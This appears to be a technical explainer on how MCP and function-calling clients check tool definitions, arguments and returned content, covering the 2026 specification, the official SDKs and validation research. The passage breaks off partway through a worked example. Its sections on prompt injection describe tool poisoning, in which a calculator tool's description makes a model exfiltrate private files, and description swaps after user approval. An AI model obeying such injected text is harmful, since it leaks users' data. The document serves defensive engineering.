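# How clients of AI tool-calling protocols should check tool arguments and returned content

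## How a tool call works

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot look up this morning's temperature, query a company's database or send an email. Tool calling is the usual way around this limit. A developer gives the model a written list of operations that other software can perform. When a task needs one of them, the model produces a structured request, and a program outside the model carries it out and returns the result. The model continues with the result added to its input and may request another operation. An agent is a model running in such a loop. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract under which the model "never runs anything on its own".

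The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared message format for these exchanges that lets an application use tools someone else wrote and operates. The current version of the specification is dated 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

The model picks a tool and the values to give it. A server is a program that offers tools and runs them on request, either on the user's own machine or on a company's computers elsewhere. The client passes messages between the model and the server. The host is the application that the person uses, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates one client for each server. In ordinary use, "client" covers the host as well, and the difference only occasionally matters.

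Servers receive only the information they need, and the full conversation stays with the host. A weather server, for example, receives a request about New York but not the reason for it, and it has no access to the user's other servers. This design rule matters for security because only the client can access the user's request, every tool definition, the proposed call and the result together. Any check that compares them has to happen in the client.

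### One call from start to finish

The specification's own example, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), is a weather lookup. The client begins by sending the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool it offers. Shortened a little, the definition of the weather tool looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get current weather information for a location",
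  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "location": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The `name` identifies the tool, and the model uses the `description` to learn what the tool is for. The `inputSchema` is a schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields and types of value a message may contain. This one requires a single field, `location`, and accepts any text string, so "New York" would pass, as would a misspelling or the contents of a private letter.

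The client then puts the definition into the model's context, which is the text the model processes to produce its next output. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, definitions for OpenAI's models go into the system message, which normally holds the developer's own instructions. When a client handles an outside server's definition this way, text written by a third party ends up among those instructions.

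Suppose the user now asks about the weather in New York. The model outputs the name of the tool and a value for `location`, and the client turns this into a request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "arguments": { "location": "New York" },
    "name": "get_weather"
  }
}
```

The `jsonrpc` field gives the version of JSON-RPC, a general convention for one program to ask another to run an operation. The `id` is a label the client picks so that it can match the response to the request. The `method` gives the kind of request, here a tool call, and `params` holds the tool's name, exactly as the server listed it, and the arguments, which are the values the model filled in. A real request also contains a `_meta` field with the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires both in every request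 because the server is not allowed to rely on information from earlier requests.

The server runs the tool and answers. Without its opening line, the weather report comes back like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "isError": false,
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Temperature: 72°F\nConditions: Partly cloudy"
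      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `id` matches the request. A `resultType` of `complete` means the server has finished; the other core value, `input_required`, means it needs more information first. The `content` field is a list because a tool may return several items, including text, images, audio and links. `isError` records whether the tool itself failed. A server can also return its answer as separate typed fields in `structuredContent`, and can publish an output schema for them. The specification's second weather tool does this, with numbers for temperature and humidity and a string for conditions, which is still free text.

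A server should normally add its own name and version to the result. The protocol does not verify either, and the specification warns implementers against basing security decisions on them.

Finally, the client adds the returned content to the conversation, and the model writes its reply to the user. The sample code in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* appends the content unchanged, in a single line. The code is only a sketch for developers, but it shows that the basic sequence can work without any check of the returned text.

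### Two kinds of error, and success

A call can fail in two ways. A protocol error means that something is wrong with the request itself; for example, it names a tool the server does not have. The response then contains an `error` field, with a numeric code and a message, instead of a `result`. A tool execution error means that the request reached the tool but the tool could not do the job. In the specification's example, a tool rejects a departure date because it is not in the future. The response then contains an ordinary `result`, with `isError` set to `true` and an explanation in the `content`.

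Bad argument values could once be reported as either protocol errors or execution errors. Model Context Protocol's proposal *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* made them all execution errors, whose explanations can help the model correct itself and try again. Clients should show execution errors to the model for this purpose. They may also show it protocol errors, though these are less likely to help. However, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, part of the documentation for the official TypeScript SDK, describes protocol errors as never reaching the model.

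Error text is written for the model to read and act on, so it enters the context as easily as a successful result does. The TypeScript kit automatically turns a fault inside a tool into an execution error with the fault's message as its text, and it skips the output schema check on any result with `isError: true`. A client that checked only successful results would therefore let unchecked error text reach the model.

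A tool call succeeds if the server returns a complete result and does not report a failure. The reported temperature of 72 degrees in New York may still be wrong, and the text may contain something besides the weather.

### Why returned text can act as an instruction

A conventional program would store or display the weather report, but a language model processes it in the same way as everything else in its context. Chrome for Developers (2026), in security guidance for people who build browser agents, explains that models treat instructions and user data alike as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Applications insert markers to show which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, and models learn in training to weight these parts differently. But the markers are also tokens in the same sequence, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow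 them.

In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for data, such as a surname. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the surname as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent defence and may never get one, because a model only ever predicts the next token. He advises designing systems on the assumption that the model can be confused.

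*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how weak the markers are. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for different roles and trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigned to each token. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, because the model was going by how the text sounded.

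The gardening conversation is one small case on one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the same pattern appeared in other models when text written in the style of a user arrived under the marker for tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Three terms describe what can go wrong. Prompt injection is text that someone places in material the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool definition. The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), with the example of a calculator tool whose description also contained an instruction to collect private files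 from the user's machine. Exfiltration is sending private data to someone who should not have it. In the calculator example, the model did this by passing the contents of the files to the server as the value of an extra argument.

That last call was perfectly well formed. The schema asked for a string, and a string is what the server got.

### Where a client can intervene

A client can intervene when it accepts a tool definition, before it sends arguments, and before it passes a result to the model.

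At the definition stage, the client has not yet called the tool or sent its server any arguments, so refusing the tool does little harm. But definitions can change. A server can announce a new list of tools at any time, and the listing in the weather example includes a hint that it stays fresh for five minutes. Invariant Labs pointed out that a malicious server can show a harmless description, get the user's approval and then replace the description. A client that checks definitions only at installation would miss the replacement, so it has to check them again whenever they change.

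A client can prevent an action only by refusing before it sends the arguments. Once the server has the request, the data has left the client and an email, for example, may already have been sent. Before sending, the client can check the values against the schema and show them to a person. It can also check them against what the user asked for, which the server cannot do. More data may go out later if the server answers with `input_required`, because the client may then ask the user a question and send the reply in a second request. In the specification's example, a weather tool asks for a GitHub username, which it has no obvious need for. A client that checked only the original arguments would let the answer through.

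The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model. The client can check typed fields against the output schema, scan the text for instructions, mark it as untrusted or withhold it. Withholding a result protects later steps, because the model would otherwise generate its next arguments with that result in its context, but it cannot undo the call that produced the result.

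Plain function calling works in much the same way as MCP, except that a developer defines tools directly for one application, with no protocol for outside servers. In the weather example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the application receives a block with an `id`, a `name` and an `input`. It runs the tool and sends back a block with the matching identifier, the content and, if something failed, an `is_error` flag. The developer has usually written the tool definitions, so checking them is likely to reveal fewer problems, but the result can contain anything that an MCP result can. Tools that the model's provider runs are an exception. With Anthropic's web search, for example, the application normally sees the call and its result only after both have happened, which leaves the later two checks to Anthropic.

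WebMCP puts the tools in web pages, where a site offers JavaScript functions to an AI agent working in the visitor's browser. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft report, not a web standard. In October 2026, Chrome for Developers was still inviting developers to join a trial of it and warning that it could change. The security guidance from Chrome for Developers covers the same three places. It recommends scanning tool descriptions before any tool runs, using a second model to compare the planned call with the user's request, and scanning the output and replacing anything that looks like an injection with an error message.

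## What the Model Context Protocol asks of clients

The specification of 28 July 2026 sets out its security duties for tools in ten short items at the end of Model Context Protocol's page on tools. Four of them bind servers. A server MUST validate all tool inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call its tools, and sanitize its outputs, which means removing harmful content from them. The other six are for clients. A client SHOULD:

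- ask the user to confirm sensitive operations
- show the user a tool's inputs before sending them to the server
- validate tool results before passing them to the model
- follow the rules on references inside schemas (`$ref`)
- set timeouts for tool calls
- log tool use for audit

No item tells the client to check arguments against the input schema, although the one on `$ref` assumes that some clients will.

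### What the capital letters mean

The introduction to the Model Context Protocol specification adopts the definitions of MUST, SHOULD and MAY from BCP 14, a document that many internet standards use. These definitions apply only when the words are in all capitals. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks something optional.

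A client can therefore send arguments without showing them to anyone, pass the result to the model unchecked and still conform to the specification, as long as its developer had a reason. Some reasons are sound, such as when a program checks a warehouse's stock overnight and nobody is available to confirm its calls. But the developer does not have to publish the reason, so a buyer cannot tell from a product's conformance to MCP whether it checks arguments or results.

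The wording on confirmation also varies from page to page. In a July 2026 draft of the introduction, hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case and so lacks the force of the capitalised word. The page on tools recommends, in capitals, that a person always be able to deny a call and that applications present confirmation prompts for operations. The list at the end of that page limits the prompts to sensitive operations, without defining "sensitive". Developers could therefore read the recommendation as covering every call, or decide to ask only before payments and deletions.

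The protocol places firmer duties on servers, but a client can rely on them very little, because it cannot see whether a server sanitized its output and a hostile server will not do so. Sanitizing is hard even for an honest server. A program can make a web page safe for a browser by stripping out the code, but the text that harms a language model may be an ordinary English sentence. A server that deleted every instruction from a user's email would also delete the sender's legitimate requests.

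The protocol sets some absolute requirements for clients. They MUST treat annotations, the labels such as "read-only" that a server attaches to its tools, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. They MUST also treat a result with an unrecognised `resultType` as invalid. Other absolute requirements cover schemas, HTTP headers and questions to the user. None of these requires a client to examine the text of a result.

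### Displaying inputs, timeouts and logs

According to the specification, showing inputs to the user helps prevent malicious or accidental exfiltration. In Invariant Labs' calculator example, a user who saw the whole call might have noticed private files among the arguments. This depends on the client displaying every value in full and the user reading it.

Some legitimate argument values are now meaningless to a person reviewing them. The July version removed sessions, so a server that needs to link calls returns an identifier, which the model copies into later arguments. In the specification's shopping example, the first call creates a basket called `bsk_a1b2c3` and the second adds an item to it. A person reviewing the second call cannot tell from the identifier whose basket it is. The server has to check, and under the Model Context Protocol's security guidance it must not treat possession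 of an identifier as proof of identity.

A timeout stops the client from waiting forever, but it doesn't show whether the action took place. If a request to send an email times out, the email may already have been sent, and an automatic retry could send it again. Logs help people reconstruct what happened, but they may contain private arguments that the client is trying to protect, so a developer also has to decide who can read them.

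### Checking a result against an output schema

For structured results, validation has a precise meaning. A server may publish an output schema with a tool. If it does, it MUST return structured results that match, and clients SHOULD check that they do. The output schema for the specification's second weather tool, without its descriptions, is:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "temperature": { "type": "number" },
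    "conditions": { "type": "string" },
    "humidity": { "type": "number" }
  },
  "required": ["temperature", "conditions", "humidity"]
}
```

This result passes:

```json
{ "temperature": 22.5, "conditions": "Partly cloudy", "humidity": 65 }
```

This one fails, because it has no humidity:

```json
{ "temperature": 16.2, "conditions": "Overcast" }
```

The failing object comes from Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, part of the documentation for the official Python SDK. In that example, the weather service behind the tool has stopped sending humidity readings. The Python server detects the missing field before sending the result and instead returns a tool execution error, which reports the failed call to the model.

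A client that runs the same check can catch the fault when the server does not. Servers from large companies also break the rule. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structuredContent`*, a developer reported that the server in Apple's programming environment published an output schema for a tool that lists open windows but returned no structured content.

The check can confirm that the required fields are present and their values have the right types, but not that the temperature outside is 22.5 degrees. The full schema describes the temperature as Celsius, but a description does not restrict the value, so a server that returned the Fahrenheit reading of 72 would still pass. A minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100 for humidity would rule out a value of 650 but not an incorrect reading of 40.

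The `conditions` field accepts any string of any length, including an instruction to the model. A schema could prevent this by listing the permitted values, such as "Sunny" and "Overcast". The schema above would also accept a fourth field full of text, because JSON Schema allows extra fields unless `additionalProperties` is set to `false`.

Tighter schemas help against faults in honest servers. They do much less against a malicious server, which supplies its own output schema and can make it fit whatever it returns. To limit what the client accepts from such a server, the client's developer has to write a separate schema. That is practical for a few familiar tools, but not for every server a user might install.

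### The text beside the structured result

According to the Python kit's documentation, the model sees only the `content` field of a result, while `structuredContent` is for the application's own code. The output schema covers only `structuredContent`, so a client can receive a valid object while the model reads invalid data.

The specification recommends that a tool repeat its structured data as JSON in `content`. In its own example of a tool that lists users, however, the structured result is a list of two records with identifiers, and the text is an English sentence with the users' names and email addresses. The specification does not require clients to compare the two. A server could return a temperature of 22.5 in the validated object and a different temperature, or an instruction, in the text. A client can avoid this by giving the model only the validated object, but it then loses anything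 that only the text contained.

Many tools return only text, because output schemas are optional. The specification recommends that clients validate results before the model sees them, but for text it does not define a test to pass or a category of content to remove. One developer might set a maximum length, another might run every result through a second model that looks for injections, and both could say that they validate results. A stricter rule would be hard to write because nobody yet has a dependable way to separate instructions from data in text.

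### References that point outside a schema

A schema can refer to a definition instead of repeating it. In the Python kit's daily forecast example, the schema defines a weather reading once and uses `$ref` to apply it to every day in the list. JSON Schema, the standard MCP uses for its schemas, also lets a reference point to a web address.

That is risky when the schema comes from an untrusted server, because if the client automatically fetched the address to complete the schema, the server could make it send a request to any machine the client can reach. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. A client inside a company's network may reach machines that outsiders cannot, including services that provide login credentials for the company's cloud account. The Model Context Protocol's guidance describes the same danger for the web addresses that clients fetch when they log in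 to a server.

Under the Model Context Protocol's base protocol overview, clients and servers MUST NOT fetch network references automatically. A developer MAY offer a mode that does, but it MUST be off by default. This mode SHOULD accept only hosts on an allowlist, or at least refuse local and private addresses. It SHOULD also limit the time and size of fetches and log what it fetches.

If an unresolved reference makes validation fail, the software SHOULD reject the schema instead of accepting any value for the missing part. Otherwise a server could disable a check by pointing part of its schema at an address the client will not fetch.

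A malicious schema can also stall a client without any network request. JSON Schema lets an author combine alternatives and conditions, and a deeply nested combination may take a validator a long time to process. The specification therefore recommends limiting schema depth, the number of subschemas or the time allowed for each validation.

### Argument values in HTTP headers

Remote MCP servers receive requests over HTTP. Each request has a body, which holds the MCP message, and headers, which are short labelled lines before the body. The July version lets a server mark a parameter with `x-mcp-header`, and the client then copies that argument into a header. In the specification's example, a database tool marks its `region` parameter. When the model fills in `us-west1`, the client adds the header `Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1`, so equipment between client and server can route the request without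 reading its body.

The server sets the header's name, so the client has to check it. The name MUST NOT be empty or contain control characters such as line breaks. A line break ends a header, so a name containing one could add an unintended header. Names MUST also differ by more than capitalisation, so a tool cannot use both `Region` and `region`. The marked parameter has to be a string, an integer or a true-or-false value.

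Clients that connect over HTTP MUST reject a definition that breaks these rules. They do so by leaving that tool out of the list, so the server's other tools stay available. They SHOULD also log the tool's name and the reason for the rejection. A client that runs a server on the same machine and talks to it directly MAY ignore the markings.

Server developers SHOULD NOT mark passwords, keys or personal data, because network intermediaries can read headers. But the client's duty to reject covers only the form of the marking. If a server marks a password parameter with a well-formed name, the definition is valid and the client doesn't have to reject it.

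### Questions in the middle of a call

When a server returns `input_required` to ask for more information, the first request ends. The client gathers the answers and sends the call again under a new `id`, with the answers attached.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) allows three kinds of request inside such a result. The server can ask the user a question (which the specification calls elicitation), request a list of the directories it may work in, or ask the client to run a prompt through the client's own model. The July version deprecates the last two, though they still work. A server may use only the kinds that the client has declared support for, so a client developer can block all three by declaring none.

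Servers can question the user in two modes. In form mode, the client displays a form and sends back what the user enters. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids servers to request passwords, access tokens or payment details by form, but it lets them decide whether to request names, email addresses and usernames. One of its example requests is for a name, email address and age. The client MUST make clear which server is asking, let the user review and change the answers before sending them, and offer clear ways to decline or cancel. Since servers supply their own names and the protocol does not verify them, a careful client would identify the server by the address or configuration entry that the user approved.

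In URL mode, the server sends the user to a web page, for example to enter an access key. The client MUST show the full address and obtain consent before opening it, MUST NOT fetch it in advance, and MUST open it so that neither the client nor the model can see what the user types. This keeps the secret out of the model's context. It also means the client can check only the address, so the user has to judge the page.

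The client should treat the user's answers as new arguments and apply the same checks to them. It also needs to limit repeated requests, because a server may keep returning `input_required` until the user provides the requested information.

The server can include a string called `requestState`, the one value that the client MUST NOT inspect. The client MUST return it exactly as it came, and the server uses it to pick up where it left off without storing anything. In the weather example, the string begins with an encoded copy of the location, New York. Because the string came from the server, returning it reveals less to the server than a new answer from the user would.

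### Changes since November 2025

The previous version of the specification, dated 25 November 2025, already had the four duties for servers and five of the six for clients. The recommendation to validate results is worded identically in both versions. Comparing the two versions with Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) shows that most of the new rules accompany new features.

| Subject | 25 November 2025 | 28 July 2026 |
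|---|---|---|
| Client duties for tools | Five recommendations | The same five, plus the `$ref` rules |
| Structured results | A JSON object | Any JSON value, including a list or a single number |
| Tool schemas | A restricted set of keywords | All keywords of JSON Schema 2020-12, with limits on references and on the cost of validation |
| Questions from the server | The server sends the client a request of its own | The server returns `input_required` and the client repeats the call |
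| Arguments in HTTP headers | No such feature | `x-mcp-header`, with a duty to reject invalid markings |
| Links between calls | Sessions | Identifiers that the model passes as arguments |

Developers had asked for looser schemas. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the change cites FastMCP, a popular Python toolkit, which had to wrap lists and single values in an object to satisfy the old rule. The change made schemas more useful but more dangerous to process, and it also introduced the rules on `$ref` and resource use.

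The new form of server questions has a security benefit. A server can now send the client a question only in response to a request from the client, so the client can show the question next to the call that prompted it.

### What the official kits check

Few developers write MCP messages by hand. Most can use an official software development kit, a library that builds the messages, sends them and reads the replies. The kits run some of the checks, but which ones they run varies by language and version.

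According to Model Context Protocol's *What's new in v2*, the client in version 2 of the Python SDK checks a server's tool list and tool results against the protocol version in use and raises an error if they do not conform. Version 1 tolerated slightly malformed replies. The check covers the structure of a message, such as whether `content` is a list, but not the meaning of its text.

Clients in two of the kits have also checked structured results against the tool's output schema. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, reproduces a test from the first version of the Python kit in which a server returns the word "invalid" for a user's age, where the schema requires an integer. The test passes only if the client rejects the result. The TypeScript client runs a similar check, but the developer bokelley reported in *fix(client): skip outputSchema validation when result is an error* that it also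 checked results marked as errors, which the server half of that kit does not check. When a tool returned structured details of an error, the client raised a schema validation error and the application never received the server's explanation. bokelley proposed skipping the check for errors, which would deliver the explanation but leave its structured content unchecked.

In Java, only the server checked tool results against the tool's output schema at first. pantanurag555 (2025) proposed adding the check to the client, which would keep a copy of each tool's schema.

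On the server side, the Python kit moved in the opposite direction. Its first version checked arguments against the input schema before running a tool's code. In the second version, the low-level server class publishes the schema but does not check arguments against it, so developers who use that class have to write the check themselves. Those who use the simpler high-level class are unaffected. The specification still requires every server to validate its inputs, but a client cannot assume that a server built with the official kit will reject a malformed argument, so there is good reason for the client to check arguments before sending them.

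Kits also differ in how they handle `input_required`. The Python client passes the server's question to a function that the developer supplied, then repeats the call with the answer. For TypeScript, felixweinberger proposed the same approach in the pull request *feat: multi round-trip requests*. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the Ruby client instead raises an error and leaves the developer to collect the answers and repeat the call.

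With this kind of automation, a person may not see the question. In the Python kit's demonstration, a bookshop server asks how many copies of *Dune* to reserve, and the developer's function immediately accepts and answers "two". The code is an illustration, but a real application could do the same. Whoever writes that function is responsible for naming the server and letting the user review the answer.

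For the remaining duties, the kit offers at most a setting. In a pre-release version of the Model Context Protocol's Python reference client, the function that calls a tool takes the tool's name, its arguments, an optional timeout, a function for progress reports and some metadata. The timeout has no default value. There is no parameter for a function that asks the user's permission or for one that examines the returned text. The application's developer has to add both around the call, along with the audit log.

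### Who should enforce the checks

In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that the protocol or its official kits should enforce safeguards. The maintainers replied that implementers, the developers who build clients and servers, are responsible for this. The introduction to the specification likewise says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and that developers SHOULD build consent and access controls into their applications.

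The July version of the MCP specification contains normative security requirements. The four duties for servers are MUSTs, and so are the ban on fetching references and the rules on consent to open a web page. A contributor to the IETF, the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards, claims in an Internet-Draft that the specification has no such requirements, which is wrong at least for that version. A fairer complaint is that the MUSTs for clients don't cover the content of results.

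Shortly before the July release, Akamai, which sells security services, credited the new version with removing several old risks, including session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers. But it objected that developers are now fully responsible for critical security boundaries. SecurityWeek did not consider the protocol itself more vulnerable than before, but said the servers people build on it give attackers more to target.

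The maintainers are right about the limits of a protocol. An MCP message can record an approval, but it cannot show that the user read the request or that any user was involved. Requiring a click for every call would also make the overnight stock program impossible, and developers who needed such programs would work around the rule.

This argument is weaker for the kits. A kit is code that runs inside the client, and the official ones already reject results that do not match a schema. The Python client could require a permission function before it calls any tool, much as it already accepts a function for answering a server's questions. A developer could still supply a function that always agrees, but would have to do so deliberately. At present, a developer who does nothing gets a client with no approval step. The drawback is that simple and automated programs would need extra code for a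 check their developers may not want.

The maintainers do require consent in some cases, including when a client opens a web page for a server. They also require it when a client lets a user install and start a local server with a single click, since this runs a program on the user's machine. Model Context Protocol's security guidance says such a client must show the full command, warn that it is potentially dangerous and get explicit approval before running it. A client can follow that rule without interpreting any text, because it only has to display the command and the warning and wait for approval. No comparable rule exists for deciding whether a paragraph in a tool result is safe for a model to read, and a kit that offered this check would need a filter that sometimes makes mistakes.

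## Checking arguments before a call: laboratory instruments

Arguments are often easier to check than results, because a tool's developer usually knows which values make sense. An electron microscope, for example, holds its sample on a stage with a limited tilt range, but a language model controlling the microscope may still generate a call that exceeds it. In *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, dos Reis and Dravid (2026) report that models routinely generate calls with correct syntax but impossible values, such as a tilt of 95 degrees, a negative exposure time or a region of interest outside the image.

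NUANCE-MCP, an MCP server, gives a model 30 tools for running a microscope, including ones that move the stage and record images. It is designed for models that run on the laboratory's own computers, because many facilities don't allow the instrument's computer to connect to outside services.

### Three stages

The model makes an ordinary tool call. The server then tries to build a typed object (a record with a fixed set of fields, each with its own type and limits) from the arguments. The server contacts the instrument's control software only if this succeeds. Otherwise, it returns an error that identifies the faulty field and the rule it broke.

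The typed object does not allow unknown fields, and its limits are physical. The stage can tilt between −80 and 80 degrees, and an exposure can last from 0.001 to 60 seconds. Some rules cover several numbers at once. For example, a region of interest needs four coordinates that are in the right order and fall inside the image.

In one test, the model was told to tilt the stage to ninety-five degrees. It sent a call with the value 95.0, which the server rejected because the limit is 80, so nothing reached the instrument software. The model reported the rejection to the operator and suggested an angle within the range. Because the check depends only on the number, wording the instruction differently would not have changed the outcome, which also makes the check useful against prompt injection.

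The first release of NUANCE-MCP scattered such checks through the code of individual tools, and out-of-range values often caused an obscure error from the manufacturer's software. The second release moved the checks to a single place that every call has to pass through.

Dos Reis and Dravid ran 135 automated tests. Of these, 120 involve no language model and pass every time. Of those 120, 22 test the schema checks, and the rest cover matters such as simulated images and message passing. In the other 15 tests, a model has to choose the tools, fill in the arguments and order the calls. With qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, 12 to 15 of these passed, depending on the run. The failures came from steps in the wrong order, which a check on one call at a time cannot detect because each call may be valid on its own. All the tests used a simulator, so they show that the software refuses bad values but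 not what would happen to a real microscope.

### Why "bounded execution" and not safety

The researchers call this property "bounded execution at the tool boundary" and say explicitly that it is not safety. The limits describe what the machine can do, which may be more than a particular sample can survive. A 60-second exposure is within the limits but could ruin a specimen that the electron beam damages easily.

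Protecting the instrument and the sample takes more than schema validation, which is the lowest layer and the only one Dos Reis and Dravid built. The further layers they list are hardware interlocks (such as switches that physically stop the stage), models of beam damage for each specimen, operator approval for risky operations, and the facility's own rules.

### Checking what a value means

Some wrong values break no formal rule. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses these in a simulator where a model can try out its calls before making them for real, so a mistaken attempt to delete a file or send an email does no harm. The simulator first applies schema rules much like the microscope server's. A second model can then check the arguments against requirements that appear only in the tool's written description. For instance, a stock-price tool may accept any string as a company's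 symbol while its description asks for a ticker. "Apple Inc." satisfies the schema, but the tool needs "AAPL".

To test the validator, the researchers had GPT-4o generate calls for simple tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. Calls that passed the benchmark's own scoring counted as correct. People sorted the failures into schema violations and errors of meaning. They then ran the validator with three different models as the checker:

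| Checking model | Correct calls accepted | Schema violations caught | Errors of meaning caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 63% |

The false positive rate was therefore zero, and the false negative rate for errors of meaning was between 29% and 37%. These rates are probably due in part to the checking model's instructions, which are to accept a value whenever it is unsure. The errors were also unintentional and came from short tasks. An attacker would choose values that look reasonable, so the validator might catch fewer of them.

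On longer tasks, removing argument validation lowered GPT-4o's success rate only from 72.0% to 70.5%. Removing the step that compares the rehearsed outcome with the user's goal lowered it to 61.5%. It is less clear whether the check on a single call uses the user's goal. The main text of *Gecko* includes the user's task among the checking model's inputs, but the appendix lists only the call and the schema. Without the task, the model could not detect that a call contained a valid ticker for the wrong company.

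### Guaranteeing the schema during generation

A model provider can also prevent malformed arguments. A model normally chooses each token from its whole vocabulary. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes software that converts the schema into a grammar, works out before each token which ones the grammar allows, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If a field requires a number, the model can write a digit there but not the start of a word.

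This technique is called constrained decoding, and OpenAI and Anthropic both offer it for tool calls as a "strict" setting. In an example from Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a booking tool needs the number of passengers as an integer. With the setting on, the tool receives 2, where the model might otherwise have written "two".

Providers differ in which parts of a schema they enforce. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists minimum and maximum values among the supported rules, but according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, strict tool use does not support them. A developer using Claude to control the microscope would therefore need a separate check to stop a tilt of 95 degrees. Anthropic also warns that Claude may return a listed value with different capitalisation from the schema, and that a refusal or an answer cut off at the length limit may not match the schema.

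Even a perfect guarantee covers only the form of the arguments. In the data extraction tests of *The Structured Output Benchmark*, all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the schema on three of the models changed the accuracy of their values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. For tool calls, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports no change in accuracy for the Llama and Mistral models, which already wrote valid calls without the constraint.

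Constrained decoding helps more when the problem is the form of the output. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested it on five small models and 14 tasks. Every model reached 100% schema validity, and prices that two of the models had written as text became correct numbers. On a task that called for both a web search and an email, however, the smallest model left out the email with or without the constraint. Another model included an email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." and got full marks, because the scoring checked only whether each field was present.

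OpenAI cautions that a model will always try to fit its output to the schema, so it may make up values if the input has nothing to do with the schema.

### What a client gains by checking again

The microscope's checks run on the server, and Gecko takes the server's place during a rehearsal. A client that repeats the schema and range checks can still catch bad arguments when a server skips those checks, and it can refuse a call before sending any private text.

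The client can also be stricter than the server. A laboratory with a fragile sample holder might limit the tilt to 30 degrees even though the server allows 80. But a client that only reuses the server's published schema inherits any gaps in it. The server's own check is still useful because some rules depend on information that only the server has, such as the size of the current image.

It is more useful to compare a call with the user's request and the rest of the session, which the server never receives. For example, the client can detect a customer's details in a field where they do not belong. The client's developer or user can also decide in advance where data may go.

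IBM's SPARC uses some of this knowledge to check each call before it runs. The check happens either inside the agent or in a gateway between the agent and its tools (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*, 2026). After applying the schema rules, SPARC uses one or more models to read the message history and judge whether the tool suits the task and whether each value has a basis in the conversation. It can also convert dates and units into the form a tool expects. If SPARC rejects a call, the agent receives an explanation and tries again.

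SPARC modestly improved GPT-4o's results on airline tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 47.0% to 48.5%, and the rate of succeeding on all four of four attempts rose from 26% to 30%. These figures measure completed tasks, not how many harmful calls SPARC would stop.

### Files, network addresses and recipients

When an argument names a destination, the client can check it against an allowlist, a list of permitted values. This check is difficult because the same destination can often be written in several ways. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend that arguments be typed, bounded and canonicalised, meaning converted to one standard form before any comparison.

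The client should work out a file path's full location, following any links and any steps up to a parent folder, before checking that the file lies inside a permitted folder. A check on the raw text could accept a path that starts in a permitted folder but leads outside it. If the files are on a remote server, the client cannot follow the links there, so the server has to do this part.

When an argument is a web address, the client should extract the host name and compare all of it with the allowlist, since a permitted name can also appear inside a longer, unrelated one. It should refuse names that resolve to private network addresses, for the same reason that it should not fetch schema references from them, and check again after each redirect. If the server fetches the address, the client does not see the redirects or the final address. A host allowlist also does not check the rest of the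 address, which can contain private data.

For messages, Surapani and colleagues distinguish recipients inside the organisation from those outside, and recipients the user approved from those the model inferred. A client could accept recipients who are both internal and approved and ask the user about all others, provided it checks the copy fields as well as the main recipient field. This does not control what the message says, and Surapani and colleagues point out in the same review that an email can pass every type check and still contain customer data from another task.

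### Five calls to one tool

Suppose a laboratory has a tool that sets the temperature of a sample. Its input schema is:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "sample": { "type": "string", "enum": ["S-14", "S-15"] },
    "celsius": { "type": "number", "minimum": -20, "maximum": 80 },
    "comment": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 }
  },
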